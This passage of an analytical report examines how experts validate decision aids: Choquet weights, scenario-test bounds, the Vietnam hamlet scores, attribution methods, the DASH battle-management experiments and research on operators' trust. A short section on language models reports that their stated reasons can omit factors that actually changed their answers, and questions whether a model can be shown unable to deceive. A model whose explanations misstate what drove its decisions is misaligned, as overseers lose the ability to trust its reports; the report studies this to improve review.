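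A general Choquet integral with 17 criteria has 131,070 weights to set, and the researchers ruled out asking decision makers for them. They proposed treating the criteria within each group as independent, as the decision makers believed they were. This would leave four interacting groups and 14 weights. But if two groups interact, individual criteria in one probably interact with individual criteria in the other, so the researchers concluded that the simplification needed more work.

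The decision makers ranked survivability first, followed by lethality, mobility and the command group. That ranking sounds informative, but it allows a wide range of importance indices:

| Group | Lowest importance | Highest importance |
|---|---|---|
| Survivability | 0.25 | 1 |
| Lethality | 0 | 0.50 |
| Mobility | 0 | 0.33 |
| Command, communications and surveillance | 0 | 0.25 |

Beliakov and colleagues acknowledge that such sparse information does not determine a unique set of weights or ranking of the vehicles. Survivability could be the only thing that matters, or all four groups could matter equally.

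They suggest two approaches. One is to choose the compatible model with the highest entropy, which spreads influence across the criteria as evenly as the experts' statements allow. This gives a definite answer, but reviewers who don't know about the rule might mistake the even spread for something the experts had said. The other is to sample the compatible models, as in the innovation study. The researchers considered current sampling methods efficient for up to about 1,000 weights, far fewer than the full problem has.

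The paper outlines these methods but reports no fitted model, so it is evidence that the problem is difficult, not that the methods solve it. It also takes as given each vehicle's scores, which come from simulations and a Bayesian network. If the simulations were wrong, experts could approve every weight and still choose a poor vehicle.

### Testing a model on the experts who supplied its data

When data are scarce, developers rely more on experts' answers, and the same few experts often review the result. Their approval is then partly circular. In the refit of the aircraft aid, about 86% of speed's importance came from the panel's own figure of 0.20. If speed's importance in the log of routine watches had been 0.40 instead of 0.22, the combined figure would still have been only 0.23. The panel would probably have approved it because it was close to their own figure, even though the figure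 from the log was twice as high.

If the model predicts the panel's held-back answers, which the same operators gave for other tracks, it has captured their policy. The test cannot show whether that policy is good, because any mistaken belief the operators share will be in both the training answers and the held-back ones.

Experts who had no part in the model or its data can provide a stronger test by judging new tracks. Operators from a different unit are better than colleagues of the original panel, but they may have had the same training as the panel. Instructors or air traffic controllers are more likely to notice a mistake that all operators make.

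Later outcomes are the most independent evidence, if people record them without using the model. In the intensive-care study, testing on patients from later years revealed faulty rules that testing on the ordinary held-out patients had missed. For the aircraft aid, the developers could record which tracks eventually needed a response, which would test the operators' priorities rather than how well the model reproduces them. They should include a random sample of low-ranked tracks, because operators who follow the aid will rarely examine those.

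### How much 60 successful tests prove

Logs contain few examples of rare situations, so developers often test a model on invented scenarios. Suppose a model handles all 60 of its test scenarios correctly. If its true failure rate is p and the scenarios are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)⁶⁰. For a failure rate of 5%, the chance is 0.046, so such a model would pass all 60 tests about one time in 22.

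The usual upper limit is the failure rate at which a perfect result would have only a 5% chance. For n scenarios, it is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

or roughly 3/n.

| Scenarios, all successful | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

An operator who examines 200 tracks a week could therefore see nearly ten failures among them, even if the aid passed all 60 test scenarios. One failure in those tests would raise the limit to 7.7%.

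These limits hold only if the scenarios are independent and representative of real use. Exercises and simulations rarely meet either condition. An exercise team may produce 60 scenarios by varying speeds and directions in six scripts. If all versions of a script tend to succeed or fail together, the developers have about six independent tests, and the upper limit rises from 4.9% to 39%.

Scenarios are also unrepresentative because people choose them for a purpose. Instructors include far more intruders than operators would see on a routine watch, because the aim is training. Simulated aircraft follow rules that programmers wrote, and the developers may have used the same rules when they designed the model. A real opponent would look for situations that the aid handles badly, and no sample of past traffic represents those.

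Random sampling from real traffic would be more representative, but it would miss most rare situations. If one track in 200 is of a certain kind, there is a 74% chance that a random sample of 60 contains none. If the aid fails on half of such tracks, those failures add only 0.25 percentage points to its overall failure rate. Developers should therefore set a separate requirement for each dangerous situation and test each requirement with its own set of cases.

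Scenarios are much better at finding faults than at measuring how often they occur, because a single clear failure shows that something is wrong. Developers can use the compatible models to choose scenarios. A track that some of these models rank first and others rank last is a good scenario, since the existing data do not determine how the aid should treat it. The operators' judgement of such a track also narrows the range of weights.

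### Changing the Vietnam hamlet scores without doing worse

Developers who cannot measure a new model's failure rate well may still be able to limit how much worse it could be than the old one. *Bayesian Safe Policy Learning with Chance Constrained Optimization* (Jia, Ben-Michael and Imai, 2024) tried this on the Hamlet Evaluation System, which the US military used to assess security during the Vietnam War. The system reduced 169 indicators for each region to 20 scores on military, political, social and economic conditions, then combined those in three steps into one security score from 1 to 5. Air Force commanders used this score when choosing targets for air strikes, giving the least secure regions the highest priority.

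In an earlier study, Dell and Querubin compared regions just above and just below the cut-offs between scores and found that the air strikes were largely counterproductive, because they increased insurgent activity and reduced civic engagement. Jia and colleagues asked whether data available at the time could have produced better scores. They used records from late 1969 and measures of security, economic conditions and civic society from January 1970.

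The researchers kept the system's hierarchy because it contained expert knowledge and made the score easy to trace. At each step, a table combines two or three scores into one. The original system used the same 25-entry table for every pair and the same 125-entry table for every triple. The researchers changed only the entries, and required that a better input could never lower the security score. In effect, the experts' structure made up for some of the missing data.

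To limit the harm from a change, the researchers estimated what share of regions, grouped by their characteristics, would do worse under the new tables than under the old. Their example compares two policies with the same average benefit of 1. The first gains 4 for half the population and loses 2 for the other half, so it harms 50% of the population. The second gains 1 for everybody and harms nobody. They looked for the tables with the best expected outcome while keeping the expected share of regions harmed below a limit, such as 10%.

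The limit makes the method change the old tables mainly where the evidence of a benefit is strong. In simulations with small samples or noisy data, a moderate limit gave better average results than no limit because it kept the method from fitting chance patterns. On the hamlet data, the method produced tables that gave less weight to military factors and more to social and economic ones, and that generally rated regions as more secure.

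The result warrants caution. The old system always gave the same score to regions with the same inputs, so the records do not show what would have happened if they had received a different one. The researchers had to fill that gap by assuming that similar regions respond similarly. In their simulations, stronger assumptions of this kind led to more harm. The 10% limit therefore applies to the harm the statistical model predicts, and the actual harm could be greater.

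The outcomes were not fully independent either. Dell and Querubin had derived them partly from the hamlet system's own data, along with military records and opinion surveys. If officials exaggerated a region's security, that could affect both the inputs and the outcome used to test them. Keeping the hierarchy also preserved any mistakes in it. For example, the original system counted one of its scores twice. If that was an error, changing the tables' entries could not have corrected it.

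## Reviewing models too complex to read

An analyst could read every entry in the hamlet tables, and an operator can read all five weights in the aircraft aid. A deep neural network may have millions of weights, and no operator could say beforehand what any of them should be. Experts can still review such a model, but they have to examine something other than its weights.

### Why single weights mean so little

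A deep network passes its inputs through layers of simple units. A typical unit multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. It passes on the total if that is positive, and zero otherwise. Suppose a network for ranking aircraft tracks has a unit that combines nearness n and speed s, and the next layer multiplies the unit's output by another weight. The same contribution to the score can come from two sets of weights:

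2 × max(0, n − 0.5s) = 0.5 × max(0, 4n − 2s)

The two networks give every track the same score, although the weight on speed is −0.5 on the left and −2 on the right. Reordering the units within a layer doesn't change the scores either, and ten units can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways. The sign of a weight doesn't show whether an input raises or lowers the score, because a later layer may multiply the result by a negative number. An expert's objection to one of these weights would therefore not show a fault in the model, since training could have produced different weights that give the same scores.

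A reinforcement-learning policy is harder still to review. It is a rule for choosing an action in each situation, and training adjusts it to maximise a numerical reward over a series of decisions. If an expert objects to one action, reviewers cannot tell from the policy's weights whether the policy is wrong, the action leads to a better result later, or the developers chose a poor reward.

A large language model has billions of weights and no fixed list of criteria, and rewording a question can change its answer. Reviewers may also be unable to obtain the weights. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) point out in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* that most methods for explaining neural networks need direct access to the weights and internal activity, but the most powerful models are often proprietary.

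### Feature attributions

A feature attribution divides the credit for one output among the inputs. It might be a map of the most influential pixels in a photograph, or one number per criterion for an aircraft track. Different attribution methods can give conflicting results even when each calculation is correct, and the corrected aircraft score is simple enough to show how.

Track 2, with a nearness of 0.6, a speed of 0.2 and a deviation of 0.7, scores 0.565. Occlusion sets one input to zero and records how far the score falls. Gradient times input multiplies an input's value by the rate at which the score changes when that input changes slightly. The Shapley method works like the importance index, but raises each input to its actual value instead of to 1.

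| Input | Occlusion | Gradient times input | Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearness | 0.360 | 0.360 | 0.240 |
| Speed | 0.030 | 0.030 | 0.040 |
| Deviation | 0.395 | 0.175 | 0.285 |

Gradient times input rates nearness twice as important as deviation, while the other two methods rank deviation first. They differ because of the term min(n, d). Nearness is the lower of the two scores, so a slight change in deviation doesn't affect that term, and the gradient method attributes none of it to deviation. If the track's deviation were 0.5 instead of 0.7, the method would attribute 0.325 to deviation and only 0.12 to nearness.

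The occlusion result also depends on the replacement value the developers choose. If they replaced nearness with a typical value of 0.6 instead of zero, occlusion would give it no importance for this track. An operator can trace all these differences to the formula. A deep network has no readable formula, so a reviewer cannot easily tell whether a surprising attribution comes from the model or from the attribution method.

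People also find attributions hard to use. Singh and colleagues asked 11 people to identify the more accurate of two networks from attributions alone. They made the worse network by randomising some of a good network's weights. They showed some examples that only the first network got right and some that only the second did, so participants could not just pick the one with more correct answers.

Participants using occlusion or integrated gradients, a refinement of the gradient method, did no better than chance at telling a damaged network from a sound one, on both film reviews and everyday photographs. They did better with the researchers' method, which scores groups of neighbouring words or pixels. It can show that "very good" is positive but "not very good" is negative, which scoring each word separately would obscure. The sample was small and the researchers were testing their own method.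 Even so, if people cannot tell the two networks apart, their approval of a network's attributions is weak evidence that it is sound.

Explaining a decision by its inputs may also leave out what reviewers need to know. Orgad and colleagues note that a radiologist needs to know whether a diagnosis depends on clinically relevant features. A map of active pixels does not show what the network recognised there. Attributions are more useful for suggesting what to test. If a map highlights a label in the corner of an X-ray, reviewers can cover the label and see whether the diagnosis changes.

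### Simpler models that imitate the original

Developers can also fit a readable model to the network's outputs instead of to the original data. For the aircraft aid, they could train a Choquet integral to reproduce a network's urgency scores, then ask operators to review the integral's weights. *CHOQOLATE* cites a 2024 project by Atienza and colleagues that similarly trained a Choquet model to explain a network that works on image pixels.

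The operators' verdict then applies to the imitation, not to the network. If only 3% of tracks are both nearby and far off their routes, the imitation could disagree with the network on all of them and still match it on 97% of tracks. Simple models tend to lose rare exceptions first, so developers should measure agreement separately for each dangerous situation.

An imitation can also agree closely with the network while using different factors. If fast aircraft usually fly high, the imitation may give weight to speed while the network uses altitude, and the two will agree until a fast aircraft flies low. An operator who approves the weight on speed has then approved something the network does not use. If the imitation is accurate enough to trust in every situation that matters, the developers can use it in place of the network, so that the weights the experts reviewed produce the ranking.

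### Intermediate concepts and CHOQOLATE

A concept bottleneck model converts its input into scores on named concepts, such as "tail" or "engine", and then decides using only those scores. Early versions needed people to label the concepts in every training image. Newer ones often use CLIP, a network from OpenAI that measures how well an image matches a phrase.

*CHOQOLATE* applies two layers of two-way Choquet integrals to CLIP's concept scores. The first layer combines the concepts into eight groups, and the second combines the groups into a score for each possible answer. Nobody had specified these groups in advance. On a dataset of cats, dogs and cars, one group combined ear, muzzle and torso, and another combined bodywork, licence plate and engine. Readers see each group as a word cloud, where a word's size reflects its importance index.

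Experts do not read CLIP itself, which converts the pixels into concept scores before the Choquet layers begin and whose weights do not change during training. Its scores do not always measure what their names suggest. In the cat pictures, the "tail" score rises even when only the face is visible, because CLIP confuses related concepts. An expert who approves the weight on "tail" may therefore be approving a weight on a score that partly measures the muzzle. The designers accept this overlap and merge the related concepts into one group, which makes the confusion easier to see but does not remove it. Reviewers can test a concept by comparing its scores on pictures with and without the thing it names.

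The readable layers are also large. With M concepts, each group has M² weights, so the 39 concepts for cats, dogs and cars give 1,521 weights per group, and a bird dataset with 226 concepts gives 51,076. The word clouds therefore summarise weights that nobody will read in full. They also leave out evidence from absent concepts. The system may classify a picture as a car partly because it shows no ears, but with no negative weights the explanation can include only concepts that are present. In air defence, a missing radio reply may be the most important fact about an aircraft, so developers would have to define "no reply" as a separate concept.

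The main practical benefit is that developers can delete a misleading concept without retraining, by setting all its weights to zero and rescaling the rest. In one test, a model meant to tell land birds from water birds had learned to rely on the background. After the researchers deleted the background concepts, the lowest accuracy for any group of pictures rose from 46.5% to 68.3%, with an uncertainty of about ten percentage points. They knew which concepts to delete because the dataset's designers had introduced the fault deliberately, whereas experts reviewing a real model would have to find the fault first.

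*CHOQOLATE* describes this edit as unambiguous, but its formula has the same overlap between min and max terms that gave the aircraft aid's first learned score two equivalent versions. Deleting deviation from each gives different results:

| Version | What remains | Nearness after rescaling | Speed after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a separate weight on deviation | 0.20n + 0.35s | 36% | 64% |
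| Without a separate weight on deviation | 0.15n + 0.35s | 30% | 70% |

The effect of an edit can therefore depend on which version training happened to produce. The researchers measured how concentrated each group was and how strongly its concepts were correlated. They did not test whether experts could find faults by reading the groups.

### A language model's stated reasoning

A language model can write out reasons for its answer, which experts can compare with their own without learning any notation. But the model generates these reasons as it does any other output, and they may not describe how it reached the answer.

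In a 2026 study, He and colleagues found that telling language models to ignore a factor left most of its effect in place. The study tested instructions rather than explanations, but its result means that a model could report ignoring a factor that still shaped its answer. Orgad and colleagues also question whether anyone can credibly claim, without understanding how a model makes decisions, that it has no capacity to deceive.

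Reviewers can test the reasons a model gives by changing one fact and asking again. They might take 100 descriptions of aircraft tracks and add to each that a senior officer is suspicious of the aircraft. Suppose the model's priority changes in 40 cases, but its explanation mentions the officer in only 10 of them. Language models can also give different answers to the same question, so the reviewers should rerun the unchanged descriptions too. If the priority changes in 15 of those, the added remark probably caused about 25 of the 40 changes, and at least 15 explanations left out the officer's suspicion even though it had changed the answer.

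A model's stated reasoning is better for finding faults than for ruling them out. An operator who reads that 200 km/h is fast for an airliner has found an error worth investigating, but even when every sentence is correct, the ranking may depend on something missing from the stated reasoning. Systems that turn a language model's judgements into factors with editable weights avoid part of this problem, because people can read the formula that determines the decision.

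### Instructors judging air-combat opponents

Experts can also judge a model by what it does in chosen scenarios, without examining its internals. The Dutch researcher Armon Toubman did this with computer-controlled enemies for training fighter pilots. His software searched a stock of small pieces of behaviour for the combination that worked best. He told Militaire Spectator (2021), a Dutch military journal, that developers could still see those pieces in the finished opponent, unlike in a deep network. He had required this so that he could keep control of the opponents, which should not be perfect if pilots are to learn from them. But a list of behaviours does not show how a fight between several aircraft will develop, so somebody still had to watch the fights.

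Sixteen pilots in teams of four flew against the generated opponents in an F-16 simulator. Toubman recorded these flights and others against opponents that professionals had written by hand. Five instructors then watched the recordings and completed a questionnaire he had designed. He told Militaire Spectator that their assessments confirmed that the generated opponents were at least as good as the handwritten ones. In his research, he concluded more cautiously that the generated opponents were valid to some extent, but that both they and the validation procedure needed more work.

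The handwritten opponents gave the instructors a useful standard, because it is easier to compare two opponents than to decide how realistic an opponent has to be. But with only five judges, it is hard to show that the generated opponents are "at least as good". On a five-point scale, they might average 0.1 below the handwritten ones, with an uncertainty of 0.5 either way, so they could be anywhere from 0.6 worse to 0.4 better. This result would support the claim only if the instructors had decided beforehand that a deficit of 0.6 was too small to matter.

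### Clinicians judging sepsis treatment

Medical researchers have trained reinforcement-learning policies on intensive-care records to recommend doses of fluids and blood-pressure drugs for patients with sepsis. Clinicians can review such a policy by reading a patient's record up to a certain hour and judging the dose the policy recommends. They should see the policy's doses mixed with doses doctors actually gave, unlabelled and in random order, so that their opinion of AI does not affect their ratings. Agreement with doctors cannot be the only standard, because the policy is meant to improve on what doctors do.

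Patients' outcomes are hard to use as a standard too, because the records show only what happened under the doctors' doses. Developers can look for patients whose doctors happened to do what the policy would have done, but long sequences soon exhaust the data. If doctors match the policy 40% of the time, independently at each of ten decisions, the chance that they match throughout is

0.4¹⁰ = 0.0001

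That is about two patients in 20,000. Statistical methods can use partial matches, but they require stronger assumptions. The problem behind the asthma rule also occurs here. The sickest patients tend to receive the highest doses, so a policy may learn to associate high doses with death.

Clinicians make much better use of their time by defining dangerous actions before they see the policy than by rating a few dozen cases. One such action might be withholding a drug that raises blood pressure from a patient whose pressure is extremely low. The developers can then count how often the policy and the doctors each take that action across thousands of records. This method finds only the dangers that the clinicians thought of.

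### Experts and language models in wargames

In a wargame, players take roles in an invented crisis and decide what their side will do. Researchers can give the same crisis to national-security experts and to language models and compare their choices. There is no correct answer to score them against, so the comparison shows how similar they are, and even that depends on the measure. With invented results for 40 teams of experts and 400 runs of one model, the choices might be:

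| Action | Escalation score | Experts | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 10% | 20% |
| Protest | 1 | 40% | 40% |
| Blockade | 2 | 40% | 10% |
| Strike | 3 | 10% | 30% |

The model and the experts have the same average escalation score, 1.5, but the model orders a strike three times as often. A planner who saw only the average might conclude that the model behaves like an expert. Reviewers should therefore compare each serious action separately.

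Four of the 40 expert teams chose to strike, so the true rate among similar experts could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 24%. The 400 runs give a much more precise estimate of the model's rate, but only for one version of the model and one wording of the crisis. A newer version or a reworded briefing could change that rate, so reviewers should vary the wording and repeat the comparison whenever the model changes.

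### The US Air Force's DASH experiments

In 2025 the US Air Force ran three experiments called DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. Software teams built tools to help battle managers, who direct aircraft and other forces during operations. In the first experiment, as MilitarySpot describes it, battle managers worked through a scenario without the tools and then similar scenarios with them, so any improvement from practice would have made the tools look more effective. The organisers could have avoided this by having half the battle managers use the tools first.

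The second experiment was about choosing a weapon for each target. According to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, and the software was about as accurate as people. In one case, a single change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%.

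Major General Robert Claude, a member of the team that led the experiments, told reporters that some of the software's plans would not have worked. He gave the example of a weapon with an infrared sensor assigned to a target under cloud (The War Zone, *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*). Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) adds that people need more expertise to correct such subtle errors.

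Checking also takes time. If a tool produced 6,000 plans in an hour and 30% were invalid, operators would have 1,800 invalid plans to find. At one minute per plan, checking all 6,000 would take 100 hours.

The third experiment produced the figures that attracted most attention. Henley (2026), who works in public affairs for the Air Force wing that hosted the event, wrote the official account, *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. Seven teams, six from industry and one from the Air Force's battle laboratory, built tools that proposed courses of action. These ranged from long-range strikes to moving aircraft to another base. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the experiments, said the best tool's plans showed "97% viability and tactical validity". People took about 19 minutes to produce their courses of action, and 48% were viable and valid.

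Henley does not say who judged the plans, what made a plan viable, whether the judges knew which plans came from software, or how many plans they judged. These omissions matter because software can produce neat, complete plans that look professional, and judges who know a plan came from software may favour or distrust it. The organisers also had an interest in the outcome, a concern that outside judges would have removed. SIGNAL Media's *Navigating 'Human-in-the-Loop' and 'Human-on-the-Loop'* reports that the seventh team included members of Ohlund's own group, which was also using the experiments to test its model of how command decisions fit together.

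If both figures are simple proportions, the software's 97% implies at least 29 plans and people's 48% at least 21. Even at those minimums, the plausible range would be 82% to nearly 100% for the software and 26% to 70% for people, so chance alone would be unlikely to explain the gap if the plans were independent. But plans for the same problem are no more independent than variations on one exercise script, so 29 plans for three problems would be closer to three tests than to 29.

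The comparison also sets the best tool against people in general. If seven tools each produced 30 plans and had a 90% chance of getting each plan right, the best tool would score 97% or more about three times in four, by luck alone. Luck of that size would not close the gap with people, but the best tool's true rate may be lower than its score. A fairer comparison would report every tool's score or test the best tool again on new problems.

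Ohlund gave other reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately put the operators under stress and given them an hour for problems outside their normal training. One operator was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. People and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, but the company behind the best tool had reorganised the briefing's spreadsheets and converted its text into a form the software could use. The 97% therefore partly reflects that company's preparation. The operators might have done better with a briefing prepared as carefully for them.

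The result provides little evidence about the fault that Claude had described. Because of limits in the simulation, the organisers introduced weather by hand, through events such as airfield closures and delays. A tool could probably do well in those conditions and still send an infrared weapon into cloud.

Most importantly for decision aiding, the headline figures compare the software with people working without it. The Air Force intends operators to use these tools, so it also needs to know how good a crew's final plans are when the crew has the software's suggestions. One participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, described some outputs as "about 80% solutions" that gave the crew a foundation to build on. A crew might fix the remaining errors, miss them, or make a good plan worse.

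The third experiment is reasonable evidence that one well-prepared tool produced acceptable plans for unfamiliar problems much faster than people under pressure. It does not show that software outperforms experienced crews at their usual work. Ohlund told Breaking Defense that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards an executable plan.

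*USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test* (Host, 2026) reported faster decisions in a follow-on experiment in May 2026, but data analysis was still under way in July. ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* described a later event that collected data on operators' workload. Speed and workload matter to a crew, but measuring them cannot replace a blind assessment of the plans.

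### What outputs and parameters can each establish

Reviewing outputs tests the whole system, including parts that no parameter describes. The aircraft aid could have sensible weights and still rank tracks badly because a sensor reports the wrong distance. Reviewers can also use outputs to compare a neural network, a set of handwritten rules and a human crew on the same problems, even though the three share no parameters. Reviewing outputs is also the only way to estimate how often a model fails, though the estimate is limited by how many scenarios are tested and how independent they are.

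A model's parameters can show how it will behave in cases that nobody has tested. The aircraft aid has no negative weights, so an operator can be certain that bringing an aircraft closer never lowers its score. To check this from outputs alone, the developers would need scores for 1,331 tracks, even if each of the three criteria had only 11 possible values. With 12 criteria, they would need more than three trillion. They could test a sample, but it might miss a region where the rule fails.

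Readable parameters also help experts notice what is missing. An operator who reads a weapon-selection model's criteria and finds no entry for cloud can object before the software produces any plans. Finding the same gap from the model's outputs would require a cloudy scenario, an infrared weapon among the options and a judge who knew that infrared weapons work poorly in cloud. Orgad and colleagues similarly note that standard tests detect failures but cannot show what caused them. The developers in the second DASH experiment still had to look inside their algorithm to find the change that would have raised validity above 90%.

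Reviewers who judge a model by its outputs also have to repeat more of their work when the model changes. Reviewers of the aircraft aid can see which weights changed and look first at the tracks those weights affect. Retraining a deep network can change its behaviour anywhere, including in scenarios it handled correctly before, so the experts would have to run the old scenarios again and add new ones.

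## How expert validation affects users' trust

A corrected model helps only if operators rely on it in the right cases. Trust here means willingness to rely on a model. Trust is calibrated when it matches the model's actual reliability, so an operator with calibrated trust uses the aircraft aid only where it works well.

Operators can trust an automated system too much or too little, and air defence has examples of both. In 2003, failures in the automated tracking and identification systems of Patriot missiles contributed to two accidents that killed three people. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes the accidents partly to a practice of defaulting to the automated settings, a form of over-reliance known as automation bias. The opposite, rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine, is called algorithm aversion. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn,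 Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the USS Vincennes, which shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. According to the paper, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected its output under extreme stress.

More trust is not always better. Suppose the aid picks the more urgent of two tracks 90% of the time on routine watches, but only 60% of the time when an opponent is jamming the radar. An operator working alone is right 80% of the time in both conditions. If jamming affects one decision in ten, the results are:

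| How the operator uses the aid | Right on routine watches | Right under jamming | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows it 60% of the time | 86% | 68% | 84.2% |
| Follows it 90% of the time | 89% | 62% | 86.3% |
| Follows it only on routine watches | 90% | 80% | 89.0% |

The operator in the second row trusts the aid more than the operator in the first row does. The second operator does better overall but worse under jamming, when mistakes are probably most dangerous.

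### The experts who checked the model and the operators who use it

Supporters of readable models in critical work argue that experts can check them and that this checking earns users' trust. The experts who check a model and the users who are asked to trust it are different people. A member of the aircraft panel knows that the exercise entries inflated the weight on speed, and may recognise the fault if it returns. An operator on a night watch has a few seconds to use a ranked list and only someone else's assurance that it is sound.

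Horowitz and Kahn draw a similar distinction, following the sociologist Niklas Luhmann. They say people trust an actor because of their own knowledge or shared experience, and have confidence in one because they believe in the norms and testing behind it. The panel can trust the aid in this sense, but a new operator can only have confidence in it. Time pressure makes it harder for the operator to check anything. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

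There is little direct evidence that checking a model makes either group trust it more. Orgad and colleagues list methods of verifying scientific models to build trust in their predictions among the concrete proposals that still lack empirical validation. In the apartment-price experiments, people who could see a model's weights were no better at noticing its worst mistakes. The nearest evidence comes from experiments on related questions, such as whether people rely on a model more when they can change its answers or are told it has been tested.

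### Adjusting an imperfect model

In Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey's *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016), people forecast how well high-school students had done in a mathematics test, and earned more if they were accurate. They could use their own forecasts or those of a statistical model, which they knew was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. The first experiment had 288 participants in a laboratory, and the second had 816 online. The researchers varied how much people could change the model's forecasts if they chose to use it:

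| Experiment | Permitted changes | Chose the model | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | None | 32% | – |
| First | Any amount, on 10 of 20 forecasts | 73% | 5.3 percentiles |
| First | Up to 10 percentiles on each | 76% | 4.7 percentiles |
| Second | None | 47% | – |
| Second | Up to 10 percentiles on each | 71% | 5.0 percentiles |
| Second | Up to 5 percentiles on each | 71% | 2.6 percentiles |
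| Second | Up to 2 percentiles on each | 68% | 1.3 percentiles |

A little control over the forecasts was enough to get people to choose the model. Those who could adjust a forecast by only two percentiles chose the model almost as often as those who could adjust it by ten, and they did not use the full adjustment they were allowed.

People who could adjust the model's forecasts also forecast more accurately. Dietvorst and colleagues attribute this to greater use of the model, which avoided many of the very large errors people made on their own, rather than to the adjustments themselves. They also cite earlier research in which people's adjustments often made an algorithm's forecasts worse. In a third experiment, people who could freely adjust the model were more satisfied with the process and more likely to believe that the model forecast better than they did. Those who could make only limited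 adjustments did better in a later round than those who could adjust freely.

In a supplementary study, people were also more willing to use forecasts from an earlier participant, who was not an expert, when they could adjust those forecasts. Being able to adjust advice can therefore make people more willing to use it, whether the advice is weak or strong.

Experts who have helped to correct a model, by whichever method, have had far more control over it than a two-percentile adjustment allows, and may think better of it partly for that reason. This is a reason for caution about their opinions, and it strengthens the case for independent reviewers. Letting operators move a track up or down the list would probably increase their use of the aid, but the developers would need to compare the moved tracks with later outcomes to know whether the moves helped.

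### Experience with AI and over-reliance

Horowitz and Kahn tested how much people rely on advice, using a task similar to the invented aid's. They showed 9,000 adults in nine countries pictures of aircraft and gave them 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether each aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. Participants then usually received advice said to come from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right or wrong.

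Horowitz and Kahn also combined each person's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it into one index. The estimated chance that a person would change their answer after AI advice was 20% for those with the lowest scores, peaked at 25% for those with somewhat higher scores, and fell to 16% for those with the highest. The researchers compare this pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know.

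This curve measures reliance rather than over-reliance, because a changed answer can be a correction as well as a mistake. Among people who had done badly in the practice rounds, about 50% of the changes that affected accuracy were improvements for those with little background in AI, compared with nearly 70% for those with the most. AI experience therefore seems to have helped them judge when to accept the advice. People also changed their answers slightly more often in the harder rounds, by about 3.5 percentage points after AI advice.

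If the same pattern holds for a particular aid, a short introductory course might leave operators at the most dangerous point, where they know the aid well enough to rely on it but do not know its limits. However, the study measured general background in AI, and its participants were members of the public.

### Experiments with cadets and serving personnel

Kahn and colleagues repeated the aircraft task in 2025 with 236 US Army cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. When the AI's advice was wrong, cadets changed their answer to match it in an estimated 8% of trials, and the public did so in 18%. The two groups' average scores for stated trust in AI were almost the same, at 0.61 for the cadets and 0.59 for the public on a scale from 0 to 1, so a questionnaire about attitudes would not have revealed the difference in behaviour.

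The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, but that figure is doubtful because it seems to include trials in which the advice agreed with the participant and there was nothing to reject. The cadets completed 1,180 of the easier trials, and random assignment would have given them AI advice in about 524. The comparison covers 516, which suggests that it includes almost all the trials with advice. The advice was right in about 258 of those, and the paper counts 229 rejections. But the cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right without advice, so correct advice can have contradicted them in only about 60 trials, or somewhat more if the time limit made them less accurate.

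The cadets' lower rate of over-reliance is better supported, though its cause is uncertain. The researchers suggest that military education and training in AI helped. But cadets also differ from the public in other ways, and the public data came from 2022, before chatbots were common. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training was "probably not representative of the average military right now".

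In experiments with Israeli military personnel, 2,015 people made decisions with a replica of a real AI targeting aid (abstract in *AI for Military Support*, Schneier on Security, 2026). *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026), written by one of the researchers, reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the AI, especially if they expected heavy collateral damage. This difference disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The researchers found no automation bias, although Shereshevsky stresses that this is a single study with clear limitations.

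Higher approval doesn't show that users' trust is better calibrated, because a participant who refuses a strike the AI recommended may be unfairly distrusting the software or sensibly avoiding a mistake. Researchers need to know which recommendations were right to distinguish these cases. The difference between the two studies may also come from the stakes. Ranking tracks for examination is more like the cadets' task than like approving a strike, so over-reliance is probably the greater danger for the aircraft aid.

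*Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024), which draws on a survey of officers, reports that US service members' trust in working with AI depends on its technical specifications, how effective they believe it is and how it is regulated. In an earlier article, *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (2023), Lushenko warned that officers can approve technologies they do not trust. A commander's approval of a decision aid is therefore weak evidence of the commander's own trust, and weaker evidence of how an operator will use the aid.

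### Aids matched to their users

DARPA, the US defence research agency, takes a different approach to trust in its In the Moment programme, which tests whether people delegate medical triage decisions more readily to a system matched to their own decision tendencies. The programme does not appear to have published results on delegation yet, but related research shows what such matching involves.

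In *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, Hu and colleagues (2024) built a set of triage scenarios that often have no right answer. Each possible choice reflects a high or low level of an attribute, such as risk aversion. The researchers used earlier research and interviews with triage experts to select attributes relevant to trust and decision-making. A language model scores well if it makes the choice that fits the attribute level it was told to adopt, so its accuracy measures how closely it resembles a type of decision maker.

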